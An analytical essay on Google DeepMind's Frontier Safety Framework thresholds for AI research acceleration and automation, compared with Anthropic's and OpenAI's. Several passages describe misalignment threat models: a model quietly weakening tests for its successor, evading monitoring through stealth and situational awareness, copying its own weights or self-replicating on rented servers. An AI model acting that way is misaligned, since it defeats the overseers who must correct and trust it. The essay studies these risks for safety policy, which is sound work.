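AI laboratories do not measure their success in downloads. The loss could be smaller in AI research, because an automatic test can often show within hours whether a new training trick works, or larger, because every promising idea needs some of the same limited supply of chips. A company that inferred a 2.8x speed-up from the coding figures would still have been badly wrong. The share of Google's code that AI writes is an even weaker measure, because it does not show whether the total amount of work has grown.

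Google seems to distinguish between automating parts of AI research and speeding it up overall. According to the excerpt in thezvi's review, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a new assessment of how far AI research inside the company has become automated. The report's headings give two findings: AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved, and there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". "End-to-end" matters because the definition concerns the pace of the whole process.

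### Anthropic's version of the test

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, asks more explicitly whether there has been a sustained 2x acceleration of progress that is attributable to AI. Like Google since version 3.0, it looks for an effect that has already happened. But it uses a numerical threshold, of the kind Google deleted, and excludes speed-ups from other sources. The 1.9x in the example above would fall well short, because AI produced only 1.2x of it.

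Anthropic's definition requires the acceleration to be "sustained", and Google's has no equivalent requirement. A new model might clear a backlog of easy improvements, double the pace of research for three months and then make little further difference. The laboratory would end up three months ahead of schedule, which matters less than a permanent doubling. Anthropic's wording excludes such a burst, while Google's leaves open whether it counts. But Anthropic's requirement also adds delay, since nobody can tell that an acceleration is sustained until it has lasted a while. Anthropic's test is therefore clearer than Google's but has the same timing problem, and an early warning is at least as necessary.

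Anthropic's latest published figure shows how hard the test is to apply. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings.

This is a remarkable change in six months, but the figure measures Claude's share of the work, while the test is about speed. If the 26% now took no human time and everything else took as long as before, research would run about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's share would have to reach half to double the pace. The true speed-up could be lower, because people still supervise the work and Claude may be doing tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. It could also be higher, because Claude presumably helps with much of the work that it does not lead. Anthropic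 does not seem to have declared by early October 2026 that the 2x test has been met, and the 26% figure alone does not show whether it has.

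## When AI research counts as fully automated

The automation level requires a model that can do all of a research team's work at about the same cost, so an AI system that leads a quarter of a company's research falls well short of it. Google could in principle test for this level without waiting to see whether research speeds up. But it would first have to decide how much of the work the model must take over and how much the work may cost. Google has changed its wording on both points since 2024.

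### What "fully" covers

In versions 1.0 and 2.0, a model had to automate the whole "AI R&D pipeline", the chain of work that leads from an idea to a better model. Google did not say what the stages are. The table gives a plausible list, with a reason each stage might still need a person.

| Stage | Typical work | Why it might still need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Setting direction | Deciding which weakness of the current model to work on | A bad choice may not show for a year |
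| Forming ideas | Reading earlier results and proposing a new training method | Most proposals fail, so taste matters more than volume |
| Designing experiments | Finding a small, cheap test that predicts what will happen in a large model | Many small gains vanish in larger models |
| Building | Writing code and preparing data | Some bugs lower quality without causing a crash |
| Running experiments | Getting chips, launching runs and restarting them after failures | Teams compete for the same chips |
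| Interpreting results | Telling a real gain from noise | A model may favour the answer that makes its work look successful |
| Large training run | Combining the changes that worked and committing thousands of chips to them | A mistake can waste months |
| Final evaluation | Deciding whether the new model is better and what to fix next | Test scores can rise while usefulness does not |

A model that handled seven of these eight stages would not reach the level. The last few tasks will probably be the hardest to automate, so years could pass between 90% and 100% automation.

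AI research can count as fully automated while people still oversee it. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reported on 30 November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, said Google would keep human oversight of AI that improves AI. A model under that oversight could still be at the automation level, because the definition concerns what the model "can" do. The model may be able to do the whole job even if company rules require a manager to approve every training run, but it cannot if the manager regularly catches mistakes that it would have missed.

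The older wording also did not make clear which work counted as part of the pipeline. It might have included designing chips, paying people to rate a model's answers, or replacing broken machines in a data centre. Google's wording in version 3.0 covers researchers "focused on improving AI capabilities", which excludes data centre technicians. It remains unclear whether chip designers are covered, because their work makes AI more powerful but they may not count as AI researchers.

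The newer wording probably also leaves out most safety research. A team that studies how to keep models under control is not focused on making them more capable, so a model could reach the level without being able to do that team's work. This seems right for a warning threshold, because a model that can automate making AI more powerful but not making it safe is more worrying than one that can do both.

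### Every team, or at least one

Since version 3.0, the threshold has required the model to be able to automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI. "Any" can mean "every" or "at least one". "She can beat any player in the club" means she can beat all of them, but in "if she beats any player in the club, she wins a prize", beating one is enough.

If Google had 100 such teams and "any" meant "every", a model that could replace 99 of them would still be below the level, and Google could show this by pointing to the one team whose work the model could not do. If "any" meant "at least one", replacing the easiest team would be enough to reach the level, so Google would have to check that the model could not replace even a small team with narrow, repetitive work.

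Models could reach the level years earlier on one reading than on the other. Suppose that models can replace one of the 100 teams today and that the number of teams they can replace doubles every six months. They would already be at the level on the "at least one" reading, and would reach it in a little over three years on the "every" reading.

"Every" is the better reading. Google's sentence has the same form as the one about the player who can beat anyone, and this reading also fits Google's reason for the threshold. In version 3.1, Google warns that unrestricted access to such a model could let someone reach much more powerful capabilities "in a short amount of time". A model that could replace only the team that cleans training data would not have that effect. Still, the first complete replacement of a team would be an obvious point to set the alert threshold, though Google does not say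 that it has set it there.

Even on the "every" reading, the test's difficulty depends on whether the model has to replace the teams one at a time or all at once. A model might do any single team's work well while the other 99 catch its errors and tell it what they need. If it replaced all 100, nobody would be left to do that. Some of the work in the first row of the table may also belong to executives, who are not on a research team. In these respects the newer test is easier than automating the whole pipeline.

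In another respect it is harder to meet. A model might be able to make a better language model from start to finish but fail at the work of a team that improves robots or image generation. It would then have automated one complete pipeline without being able to replace every team. So it is unclear whether the change in scope raised or lowered the threshold.

A team's work also changes as it uses AI. Once a model writes most of the code, the team spends its time on whatever the model does badly. A model that could have done all of the team's work in 2024 might therefore be unable to do its work in 2026. Google does not tie the comparison to a date, so the threshold can rise as models improve. This could long delay a finding that the threshold has been reached, because a team that still has people on it usually needs them.

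### What the work may cost

Google has always included a cost condition, because a model that could replace a research team only at a hundred times the price would have little practical importance. In version 1.0 the model had to do the work at "a fraction of human labor costs". In version 2.0 it needed only "a competitive cost" compared with "humans augmented by AI tools". Since version 3.0 the condition has been "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs".

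In a hypothetical team, ten researchers each cost Google $1 million a year. They use $1 million worth of AI tools and $30 million worth of chips for experiments, so the team costs $41 million. Any of three AI systems could replace the team. The systems do equally good work, need the same experiments and differ only in the cost of running the model and paying people to supervise it. The first system costs $2 million to run and supervise. The table compares this with $10 million of salaries under version 1.0 and with $11 million of salaries and tools under version 2.0. For versions 3.0 and 3.1, it adds the $30 million of experiments to both sides, comparing $32 million with $41 million.

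| AI system | Running the model | Supervision | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | 20% of the human cost: met | 18%: met | 78%: met |
| Middling | $9 million | $2 million | 110%: not met | 100%: met | 100%: met |
| Expensive | $28 million | $2 million | 300%: not met | 273%: not met | 146%: doubtful |

The largest change concerns models that do the work at the same cost as people. Version 1.0 excluded them, and every later version includes them. This made the threshold more cautious, because a model will probably match the cost of people some time before it can do the work for a fraction of that cost.

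The more a team spends on experiments, the less the price of the AI affects the comparison of total costs. The expensive system costs three times as much as the researchers' salaries, but only about one and a half times as much once experiments are included. If the team used $100 million worth of chips for experiments, the totals would be $130 million with the AI and $111 million with the researchers, a difference of 17%, which many people would call "approximately comparable".

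Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and that only a minority of it went on the final training runs of models it released (*Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, 2025).

Version 2.0 is stricter than the table suggests because it compares AI systems with "humans augmented by AI tools". If tools double what the ten researchers get done, an AI system has to match twice as much work for the same $11 million. A system that only matched ten people working without tools would fail. Google left this phrase out of version 3.0, but its researchers use AI tools, so the comparison probably still applies in practice.

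Google's definition does not specify what "all-inclusive" covers, so the same model could pass or fail depending on the accounting. Google could count the chips its models use at what they cost to run, or at the price a customer would have paid for them, which may be several times higher. It could also add a share of the cost of training the model. Assigning the whole training cost to one team would make any replacement look extremely expensive, while spreading it over everyone who uses the model would add almost nothing.

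The cost of supervision could also grow. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that one of the main tools companies use to check whether models follow users' intentions is becoming less effective, as Fortune (2026) reported in September. If companies have to replace automatic checks with people, an AI team will become more expensive even as its work improves. A system that needed constant correction would not count as fully automating the work, whatever its cost.

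A model that falls short of the threshold only on cost may soon meet it. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, Cottier, Snodin, Owen and Adamczewski (2025) found that the price of reaching a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the task. Even at the slowest rate, a system that costs three times as much as human researchers would match their cost in about six months. Research agents may not follow the same trend, because they often process far more text than a chatbot does. Still, a company whose model misses the threshold only because it costs three times too much should probably prepare as if the model had met it.

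### How research could feed on itself

In version 1.0, Google added that full automation was "potentially enabling hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities". In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. The equation for hyperbolic growth gives an infinite quantity on a particular date. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying before that date, but progress could be extremely fast until then.

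A simple model shows where this could come from. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software, measured by how much a given set of chips can do with it, and let $R$ be the amount of research effort. The growth rate of $A$ is then

$$g = c\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and doubling their number less than doubles the results. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

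When people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. If hiring stops, $A$ keeps rising and growth slows down. When AI does the research, better software also means more or better researchers on the same chips, so $R$ rises in step with $A$. Putting $A$ in place of $R$ gives

$$g = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, the growth rate rises as the software improves and growth is hyperbolic. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If $\lambda$ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last, even with no people involved. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

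| $\lambda-\beta$ | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| −0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | 48 months |

In the top row, the times for infinitely many doublings add up to about 41 months, so the equation predicts an infinite quantity at that point.

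Full automation therefore does not guarantee hyperbolic growth, which also requires that doubling research effort eventually yield more than one doubling of software quality. This can happen even as ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, or a little over four doublings of effort. Over the same four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times, which is nearly five doublings for each doubling of effort. By this rough measure, chip research would have comfortably met the requirement, though AI software may behave differently. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) reviewed the evidence on software and concluded that the feedback could plausibly overcome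 diminishing returns.

The cost condition affects how soon research speeds up. If an AI team costs a tenth as much as a human one, Google could immediately buy ten times as much research for the same money. If it costs the same, research speeds up only as the software gets better or cheaper, or as Google spends more. The version 1.0 threshold therefore marked a point where research might already be accelerating rapidly, while the later thresholds are closer to the point where that acceleration could begin.

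The threshold has been easier to apply since Google dropped the phrase "hyperbolic growth" in version 2.0, because evaluators can judge whether a model can do a team's work without predicting the shape of future growth. Google kept a milder version of the idea, warning about reaching much more powerful capabilities in a short time. That warning applies to someone with "adequate computational resources", and the most serious doubt about runaway growth is whether those resources would be available.

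### Whether a shortage of chips would prevent it

The equation above leaves out computing power. AI researchers have to test their ideas with experiments, and the computing power available for those experiments does not grow when the software improves. A million AI researchers sharing the chips of a thousand people might spend most of their time waiting for chips to become available.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with the formula

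$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}+\tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $Y$ is research output, $L$ is thinking and $C$ is computing power for experiments. The number $\rho$ shows how easily one can replace the other. Start with all three quantities at 1 and let thinking grow without limit while the supply of chips stays fixed. If $\rho$ is −1, output can never more than double. If $\rho$ is −0.25, it can rise up to 16-fold. If $\rho$ is zero or more, it has no ceiling. (At exactly zero, the formula turns into a simple product of powers of $L$ and $C$.) A fairly small difference in $\rho$ separates a modest gain from an enormous one, so it would help to know its value.

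In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily thinking can replace computing power in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all the computing power available for research, they found that thinking could replace it quite easily. But experiments may have to grow along with the largest models, so that the same chips support fewer useful experiments each year. When they accounted for this, they found that thinking was a poor substitute for computing power.

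Both results come from a decade in which companies added researchers and chips together, so neither is much evidence of what would happen if research labour grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same. But the contrast between them shows that the disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or have to experiment at close to full size. Better software eases the shortage of chips only in the first case, by reducing the compute that small experiments need.

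In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence that AI research needs large experiments. They tested important inventions of the past decade in small models and could account for only a small part of the efficiency gains that other researchers had estimated. Most of the gains they could explain came from changes whose benefit grows with model size, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A researcher who tested the transformer only in tiny models would have underestimated its benefit.

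Chips limit research as people now do it, but AI might do it differently. It could spend a week working out which of a hundred experiments is worth running, check every line of code before using any chips, or stop a failing run within minutes. Human researchers rarely work this way because their time is expensive too. These savings could be large, but a company can make them only once. A tenfold gain from avoiding waste would speed up research a great deal without making each later doubling faster than the last.

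Companies act as if chips matter. Mathur reported that Kavukcuoglu counts computing infrastructure and custom chips among Google's advantages, and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. Much of that spending serves customers, so it is weak evidence that chips matter for research.

A shortage of chips seems more likely to limit the growth that follows full automation than to prevent it. A large jump followed by slower progress looks more plausible than the pace in the top row of the doubling table continuing for years. But the best data supports both answers, so Google was probably right to remove the growth claim from its definition.

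### Reaching one level without the other

We can test how the two thresholds fit together by extending the earlier formula for coding to all of research. If AI takes over a share $s$ of the time in a project and does that part $k$ times as fast as people, the project runs

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

times as fast as before. The result depends heavily on $k$. An AI that did half of the work instantly would double the speed of research, while one that did it at human speed would change nothing.

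The next table applies this to five invented cases in which Google is already using the model. It also converts the speed of research into the overall pace of AI progress, assuming, as before, that algorithms supply about 41% of total growth.

| Case | Speed of research | Pace of AI progress | Acceleration level | Automation level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half of the work instantly | 2x | 1.4x | Doubtful | Not reached |
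| AI does 95% of the work instantly | 20x | 8.7x | Reached | Not reached |
| AI replaces one team in 100 and works ten times as fast | 1.09x | 1.04x | Not reached | Reached only if "any" means "at least one" |
| AI does everything at three times the cost of salaries and ten times as fast | 10x | 4.7x | Reached | Doubtful, because of cost |
| AI does all human work instantly at a comparable cost, but 80% of the time goes on waiting for experiments | 1.25x | 1.1x | Probably not reached | Reached |

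The 95% case shows how much research could speed up before reaching the automation level. The 20x figure is generous. If AI did its share ten times as fast as people, research would run about 6.9 times as fast, and if AI were only three times as fast, research would run 2.7 times as fast. Even a 2.7x speedup could be enough to reach the acceleration level, although it would fall short of the 2x example for AI progress as a whole. The speedup also depends on whether 95% refers to time or tasks. If AI instantly did 95% of the tasks but those tasks had taken only 60% of the time, research would run 2.5 times as fast.

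The figures for a single replaced team come from a different calculation, because teams work side by side. Ninety-nine teams carry on as before and one does the work of ten, so the total rises from 100 to 109. This is another reason to doubt the "at least one" reading, under which the higher threshold could apply to a model that makes hardly any difference to research. (The result would be quite different if every other team had been waiting for that one, or if Google could turn extra copies of it to other problems.)

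A system that costs more than the researchers it replaces is the hardest case for Google's wording. If a company had 3,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year, replacing them at three times the price would cost $9 billion a year, about 4% of what Alphabet expects to spend on infrastructure and related projects in 2026. A company with that much money might pay, particularly if the research ran ten times as fast, but the definition doesn't count speed. The system would fail the cost condition in versions 1.0 and 2.0. Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, whether it qualified would depend on how much the company spends on experiments. The acceleration level would eventually cover the system, but only after the company had used it and research had sped up.

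In the last case, Google has replaced its researchers completely and the pace of progress has barely changed. The higher threshold would still be useful, because someone with more chips than Google could get more out of the same model. Reaching either level doesn't guarantee reaching the other, though the name "automation" can misleadingly suggest a stage that comes after acceleration.

What companies say about their own research suggests that acceleration will come first. Kavukcuoglu said that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and that this is driving the recent leap in Google's models, according to Mathur. In October, Google had reported no significant end-to-end acceleration in its assessment of Gemini 4 Argon. Either its newer models have changed the picture or he was using a looser standard than the framework's, but he was plainly describing partial automation under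 human control. OpenAI took a similar line in September, writing that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that improves itself again and again.)

### OpenAI's version of the thresholds

OpenAI includes both ability and speed in its top threshold. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, lists AI self-improvement as one of three areas of risk. A model reaches the lower threshold, High, if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches the upper threshold, Critical, if it amounts to "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains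 this for several months. A fifth of the time is a 5x speed-up, which by the formula above requires AI to do at least 80% of the work. Because either condition is enough, a superhuman model held back by a shortage of chips would still count, and so would a less capable one that made research five times as fast. OpenAI also keeps a dated baseline, which Google has dropped, and sets no cost condition. But "superhuman" is a higher standard than matching a team at Google. The post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls the Critical threshold too permissive, and impossible to measure because OpenAI defines neither a "generational improvement" nor "several months". It proposes instead that companies stop when AI can complete, half of the time, tasks that take a person two months, as measured by the research organisation METR. OpenAI may well change these thresholds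 soon, because it said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

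## The harms the thresholds are meant to catch

Faster AI research could bring better medicines as easily as better weapons, so Google needs a further argument to connect it with severe harm. In 2024 that argument depended on a hostile person getting hold of a model, but by 2026 Google had added ways that harm could happen without a hostile person.

### The argument from theft

In version 1.0, Google treated AI research as a form of misuse. Its case for the acceleration level can be set out in five steps:

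1. A model can greatly speed up AI research.
2. Google manages the model badly, and malicious people get hold of it.
3. They have enough chips and skill to put it to work.
4. With its help, they build powerful models that they could not otherwise have built, or not so soon.
5. They use those models to cause serious harm.

Step 4 makes this theft worse than most. An ordinary stolen model soon falls behind the best models, but a thief who has a model that is good at AI research can use it to help build its successor, and can train that successor without safeguards.

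According to Google, the danger in step 5 would grow if AI models by then had abilities like those in its other CCLs, such as helping a non-expert to develop a known biological weapon. The acceleration level therefore had no harm of its own and only shortened the time needed to reach the other levels. The automation level was different because Google thought anyone with that capability could soon reach abilities beyond those in any other CCL.

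Step 3 looks weakest. A criminal gang might be able to run a stolen chatbot, but it would be unlikely to manage thousands of artificial researchers and their experiments. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) acknowledges that most of the company's threat models for AI research involve well-resourced actors. These are mainly states and large companies, which are few but better able to steal a model. Some already have strong AI laboratories and would gain less from the theft. The argument is strongest for a state with plenty of chips and mediocre researchers.

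In version 2.0, Google still classed AI research as a misuse risk, and theft remained the main concern. Google DeepMind (2025) highlighted the "particularly high security levels" it recommended for these thresholds when it announced that version. But Google also added a concern about "potentially destabilizing" progress, which fits the misuse label badly because a law-abiding company could cause instability by moving too fast.

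Google wrote in its list of future work that the research levels might require "measures beyond security and deployment mitigations", meaning more than guarding the weights and controlling how people use the model. Those two protections address theft and misuse, so Google seems to have had other dangers in mind as well. It said it was researching the right response, but it did not repeat the remark in version 3.0 or 3.1.

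### Harm without a thief

Google gave AI research its own domain in version 3.0 of its framework and named two dangers besides misuse by outsiders. A model capable of AI research might be better able to undermine human control, and its abilities might lead companies to deploy models more widely, which would increase the risk.

If a model speeds up research, every team will be tempted to run more copies of it, give it wider permissions and require fewer approvals. Each precaution will then hold back more research than it did when the model was less useful.

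Google also slightly widened its warning about the automation level. In version 2.0, the warning concerned what "an actor" with enough computing power could do with such a model. Version 3.0 changed this to "an actor (or AI systems)", which made the model itself a possible source of harm. Flynn and colleagues based this wider view on the model's potential for "undirected action" and the likelihood that companies would build such models into their own AI development.

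In version 3.1, Google merged the AI research and development domain with misalignment and listed the routes to severe harm as "misalignment, misuse or structural risks". This version is tidier but less informative, because Google dropped the sentence about the temptation to deploy and did not define structural risk.

The report on Gemini 3 Pro, published five months earlier, is a better guide. In it, Google DeepMind listed four main threat models. The first is misuse, through the spread of dangerous abilities to malicious actors. The second is growing dependence on AI systems without good reason to trust them, which exposes research to misalignment. The third is large gaps in research automation that destabilize relations between countries or concentrate economic power. The fourth is progress too fast for institutions to follow. The last two are presumably what Google now calls structural.

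Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind had also defined these categories in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in April 2025. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental work.) In misuse, a user means to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. Structural harm comes from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

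### Which level catches which harm

The first harm is misuse. For example, a state could steal a newly trained Gemini model before Google has used it for research, strip out the safeguards, run thousands of copies in its own data centres, and a year later have a model that can plan attacks on power grids. The automation level suits this case because it depends on what the model can do. However, it could miss a model that automates research only at a high cost, and a government might be willing to pay ten times what Google would consider comparable. The acceleration level does not cover this case because nobody had used the model for research when it was stolen.

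Misalignment can cause harm without any theft. For example, Google might have a model write the tests for its successor. If the model acquired an unintended aim during training, it could quietly weaken a test so that a successor with the same aim would pass. This requires access and concealment but no particular speed, so the pace of research might look normal. The automation level is still of some use as a warning, because when a model does all of a team's work, nobody on the team is left to notice a bad test. But a model could do the same damage while handling a tenth of the work, well below both research levels.

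Structural harm could occur if Google doubled its pace of progress and its rivals cut their safety testing from twelve weeks to three to keep up. Laws would also become outdated faster. If a parliament needs two years to pass a law on AI, and a new generation of models arrives every six months instead of every year, the law will be four generations out of date when it takes effect instead of two. All of this could happen without any model disobeying anyone, and even if every company involved would have preferred to go slower.

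The acceleration level catches this path best, because it refers directly to the pace of research. The wording "has been used" also makes more sense here than it did for theft, since a model has to be used before it can speed up research beyond what legislatures can keep up with. Google adopted that wording in the same version that took AI research out of the misuse category. It has not connected the two changes, but they are consistent with each other. The automation level is less reliable here, because AI could greatly speed up research while people still did the last few per cent of the work.

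However, Google's stated reason for stronger security at the acceleration level is still mostly to prevent theft. Securing the model weights is the main protection attached to this level, but it does little to slow a race between companies, which is the harm the level is best suited to detect.

Google DeepMind expects acceleration and automation to appear together, but it keeps a separate level for each because it thinks either one alone could raise some of the risks. That seems right, since neither level covers all of the cases above.

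Nobody knows how likely any of these paths is. For cyber attacks, the company studied more than ten major attacks from the past 15 years and asked experts what each stage had cost. For AI research, it had no history to study and did not try to quantify the harm. It used its overall judgment to set the levels where stronger safeguards were needed. The argument for those levels therefore rests on how plausible each step seems, and there is no data to confirm or refute step 3 of the theft argument.

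### Less time to react

Shah and colleagues explain why acceleration matters more fully than any version of the framework does. They think automated research could plausibly accelerate itself. They worry mainly that people would then have very little calendar time to notice problems and respond.

They also assume that AI abilities grow fairly smoothly with more computing power and research effort. They do not assume the same about growth over time. This distinction matters for testing. Suppose each step in ability is small enough for careful testers to handle, but takes six months to test. The testers have time to spare if a step arrives every year, but if one arrives every three months, they must skip half of the steps, hold models back or test faster, even though the steps are no larger.

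One answer is to speed up safety work too, and Shah and colleagues suggest that AI may have to do more of it. If safety research speeds up as much as everything else, it might not fall behind. I expect this to help with testing and technical research, which AI could do, but much less with legislation or public debate. It also depends on trusting the AI that does the safety research, which again raises the problem of a model weakening its successor's tests.

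The paper focuses on technical approaches to misuse and misalignment and sets structural risk aside. Google refers readers to the paper's misalignment chapter for possible safeguards at the AI research and development levels. Structural risk therefore has the least developed response of the three kinds of harm that Google names in version 3.1.

### Two meanings of "autonomy"

The autonomy domain in version 1.0 had little to do with AI research. Google defined its single level as a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Such a model might do freelance work online, spend the earnings on servers and start new copies that did the same. Google classed even this as misuse, out of concern that bad actors could start such a model and that its activity would be hard to contain.

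When Google removed the autonomy domain in version 2.0, it moved most of the risk to a new section on misalignment. For the misuse that remained, Google judged that RAND security level 2 would be enough and that deployment needed no stronger safeguards. From then until version 3.0, it used the word "autonomy" for the full automation of AI research.

The move to misalignment left a gap, because the new levels concerned a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight, not its ability to earn money and rent servers. A stolen model that a thief deliberately set loose would have no overseers to deceive and would need income more than stealth. No later version has a threshold for this scenario. The closest is a remark in versions 3.0 and 3.1 that good security also guards against a model copying its own weights out of Google.

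### The stealth and situational awareness level

The misalignment section of version 2.0 had two levels of "instrumental reasoning", which means working out what would help to achieve a goal. For instance, a model asked to finish a task might reason that it cannot finish if someone switches it off. A model reached level 1 if it had enough situational awareness and stealth that Google could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control without further safeguards. Situational awareness means finding and using facts about its own deployment, such as whether anyone reads its logs. Stealth means getting around basic oversight. A model reached level 2 if Google could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

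Level 1 survives almost word for word in version 3.1 as the stealth and situational awareness TCL. Level 2 has gone.

| What the model can do | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up or automate AI research | Two levels, under misuse | Two levels, under misuse | Two levels, in their own domain | Two levels, merged with misalignment |
| Pay for and run copies of itself | Autonomy level 1 | No level | No level | No level |
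| Possibly undermine control under basic oversight | No level | Instrumental reasoning level 1 | Same, as an illustration | Stealth and situational awareness TCL |
| Possibly undermine control despite monitoring | No level | Instrumental reasoning level 2 | Same, as an illustration | No level |

In version 3.0, Google called both instrumental reasoning levels illustrative and attached no rules to them for accepting risk. Version 3.1 keeps one of them, with the same ability, but makes it a TCL, which ranks below the CCLs. Google must now periodically assess the misalignment risk from any model that reaches this level, including risk from use inside the company.

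Google has not explained the lower rank, but a plausible reason is that a model would need much less capability to get around "basic oversight" than to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. Researchers at the company studied that kind of sabotage (Phuong and colleagues, 2025). According to Google DeepMind's summary of their argument, the model would need only basic situational awareness but would have to match the best humans at stealth.

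If so, the framework ought to have something at the higher bar, and level 2 came closest. In version 2.0, Google could argue that a model was safe either because it was incapable of substantially undermining human control or because an automated monitor, tested against deliberate attempts to evade it, would catch the model if it tried. A model reached level 2 when neither argument held. Without that level, Google no longer names a point at which monitoring stops being enough, although it still gives monitoring of a model's written reasoning as an example of a safeguard.

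Outsiders would very much want to know when monitoring stops working, and a named threshold makes it more likely that they will find out. Google could fairly reply that its assessments must now consider whether a model might get around its safeguards, and that the only remedy it ever offered for level 2 was more research. Its change log for version 3.1 does not mention that level 2 was removed.

The newsletter review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the TCL's definition "notably vague", objects that it is unclear which tests would decide whether a model has reached the level, and considers this arguably the most important TCL to get right. Much of the difficulty comes from the words "cannot rule out". A model can reach the level because it is dangerous or because Google's tests are too poor to show that it is safe, so better tests could take it back below the level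 without any change to the model. This rule is cautious and probably good for a first alarm, but it makes the result depend partly on how much Google knows about the model. The finding on Gemini 4 Argon is uncertain in two ways, because Google could not rule out that the model was approaching a level that is itself defined by what Google cannot rule out.

### Whether the merger helped

The newsletter's author supposes that Google merged the two domains because their threat models and safeguards are similar. It makes sense to assess them together, because a model needs both opportunity and ability to sabotage AI research. The research levels roughly indicate opportunity, since they reflect how much of the work AI has taken over, and the TCL concerns ability. The merger also brought misalignment into Google's formal process for accepting risk for the first time.

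However, the tiers in what Google calls a "tiered approach" measure different things. The lower tier measures a model's ability to evade oversight, while the upper tiers measure its ability to do research. A model that became extremely good at deception but remained a mediocre researcher would never rise above the TCL. A report that it had reached no CCL in "ML R&D and misalignment" would be accurate, but it could leave a careless reader much less worried about misalignment than they should be.

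The merged name also leaves out structural risk and misuse, even though the theft argument is still the main reason Google gives for guarding these models. In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind put the whole domain in a chapter with an even narrower title, "Loss of Control". A parliament that cannot keep up with AI progress has lost control in a sense, but that is very different from a deceptive model taking control. The chapter assesses AI research risks and loss-of-control risks separately, apparently because Google found that it had to separate them again to assess them.

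On balance, the merger has improved Google's handling of misalignment but made the research levels harder to interpret. Google could fix most of that confusion without splitting the domain, by listing beside each level the harms it is meant to catch. It has already done most of this work in the four threat models in its Gemini 3 Pro report.

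## What Google says it will do when a model reaches a threshold

If a new Gemini model reached the acceleration level after a year of use in Google's research, and further training then took it to the automation level, Google's response would depend on which version of the framework it was following.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security at the acceleration level | Not assigned | RAND level 3 | RAND level 3 | RAND level 3 |
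| Security at the automation level | Not assigned | RAND level 4, if the whole field adopts it | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0 |
| Google needs a safety case before | Not assigned | General public release | External release or "large scale" internal use | External release or "high-risk" internal use |
| If safeguards are not ready | Google "would" pause work or add protocols | Google "may" pause work | No explicit pause, but conditions for accepting the risk | As in 3.0, with tighter wording |
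| Who approves | Not stated | Three councils, named as examples | An unnamed "governance function" | As in 3.0 |

In version 1.0, Google described five tiers of security, from ordinary measures such as multi-factor authentication to a system in which people generally cannot reach the weights, and four tiers of safeguards for deployment. It did not say which tiers a model at either research level needed, but promised to work that out later. Google's security tier 1 roughly matched RAND's level 3, and its tier 4 roughly matched RAND's level 5.

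### Which thieves the security levels should stop

Google first matched the two research levels to RAND security levels 3 and 4 in version 2.0. To create the scale, RAND (2024) interviewed more than 30 experts, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and defined each level by the class it should usually stop.

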